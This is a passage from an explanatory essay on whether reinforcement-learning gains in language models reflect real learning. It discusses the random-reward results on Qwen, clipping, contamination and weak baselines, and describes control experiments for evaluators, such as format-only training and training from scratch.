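Coin tosses carry no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. A researcher who had run only the first version of the experiment might have credited all 29 points to the correct answers.

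The effect depends heavily on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release.

Shao and colleagues explain the gains by a detail of the training algorithm called *clipping*, which limits how far one update can move the probability of a token. Suppose the limit is 20% of the current probability in either direction. A token that the model chooses 10% of the time can move to between 8% and 12%. A token that it chooses 90% of the time can fall only to 72%, but its upper limit is 108%, so clipping never stops it from rising. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so on balance the model does more of what it already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math tended to reason in the style of computer code, which helped it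 with the problems.

Another explanation is contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) found that a Qwen model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions from their beginnings, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only about 4%. On new problems that Qwen couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Contamination alone doesn't explain why the model did so poorly before training if it had already memorised the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the inside of the network and argues that the training activates shortcuts to memorised answers.

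The original model's score may also understate its ability. *Reasoning or Memorization* found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, made the original model perform much worse. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official scores for the same models. They argue that some of the reported gains come from measuring the original model badly. A starting score that was too low would explain part of a gain under any reward, if training helped the model cope with the prompt.

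Later work has weakened the clipping account but has not established an alternative. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, a change that can also lock in poor solutions. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also gain. It treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

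*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) suggests that contamination is an incomplete explanation. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens, and the only mathematical content was an instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens without the instruction gave a very different result. The questions contained no real problem, so the model can't have learned mathematics from them or been reminded of a particular problem. The instruction seems to have prompted useful habits that some of the random updates then strengthened. Recall could still have contributed to the final score if the held-out problems were in OLMo-2's training data.

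Many of the puzzle studies started from Qwen2.5 models and tested them on MATH, so they may have the same problem. An evaluator can check by training another copy of the model on the same puzzles with random rewards. If that copy gains as much on the mathematics test, the gain didn't come from rewarding correct solutions. Repeating the experiment with a model from another family is also worthwhile, because the maths training in *REASONING GYM* helped Qwen much more than Llama.

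### Subtracting a format-only control

A *format-only control* is a copy of the original model that gets the same training puzzles, algorithm and number of steps, but earns its reward for the right layout regardless of the answer. Suppose an evaluator gets these scores:

| Model | ID | OOD | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Format-only control | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
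| Trained on correct answers | 85% | 45% | 40 points |

The trained model's 25-point gain on the OOD test is weak evidence of transfer, because the control gained 20 points without any reward for being right. That leaves a difference of 5 points, compared with 40 on the ID test, where the trained model gained 55 points and the control 15. Rewarding correct answers taught the model a lot about the training puzzles but little that helped with the others. With the 300 OOD puzzles in the earlier plan, the 5-point difference could easily be chance.

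The gap alone would have been misleading in the opposite direction, because its growth from 10 points to 40 might suggest that training had damaged the model's ability to generalise. The model solves more than twice as many OOD puzzles as before, and the gap grew because the ID score rose faster.

Layout may not account for all 20 points that the control gained. If the original model worked out 40% of the OOD answers but wrote half of them where the verifier couldn't find them, relaxed parsing would raise its score from 20% to 40% without any training. If relaxed parsing raised it only to 25%, most of the control's gain would have come from something else, such as the model finishing its answers more often or using a method it already knew. The experiments with random rewards make this quite likely. Such an improvement may be useful, but the model didn't learn it from the puzzle solutions.

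Subtraction also assumes that the effects are additive. If the trained model had learned the layout less well than the control, for instance, the remaining 5 points would understate how much it had learned about solving puzzles. The evaluator can check for this by comparing how often the verifier finds an answer in each model's replies.

If there is no money for another training run, researchers can put a few solved examples in the original model's prompt to show it the expected layout. Chandak and colleagues argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted this way before anyone claims that its reasoning has improved.

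### Training a model from scratch

All these controls start from a pretrained model, so they don't show how much of its success comes from pretraining. A network that starts from random weights and trains only on the evaluator's puzzles has no earlier abilities, and it can't have seen the test puzzles elsewhere. If it solves OOD puzzles, as the graph networks did with Tatham's puzzles, it must have learned how from the training set or have a design that suits them.

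If a network with no pretraining does as well as the language model on an OOD test, passing the test doesn't require pretraining. If the language model does much better, pretraining probably helped, but the comparison can't show whether the model learned a general skill or memorised the answers. To find out, the evaluator needs training data that outsiders can search, or puzzles from a family invented after the model's release.

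Comparing a small network with a language model works best on puzzles that need no language. An evaluator can give both the same Sudoku grids, although the two will still differ in size and design. They can't be compared this way on a riddle about chameleons, because a network trained only on a few thousand riddles will probably fail to understand the question.
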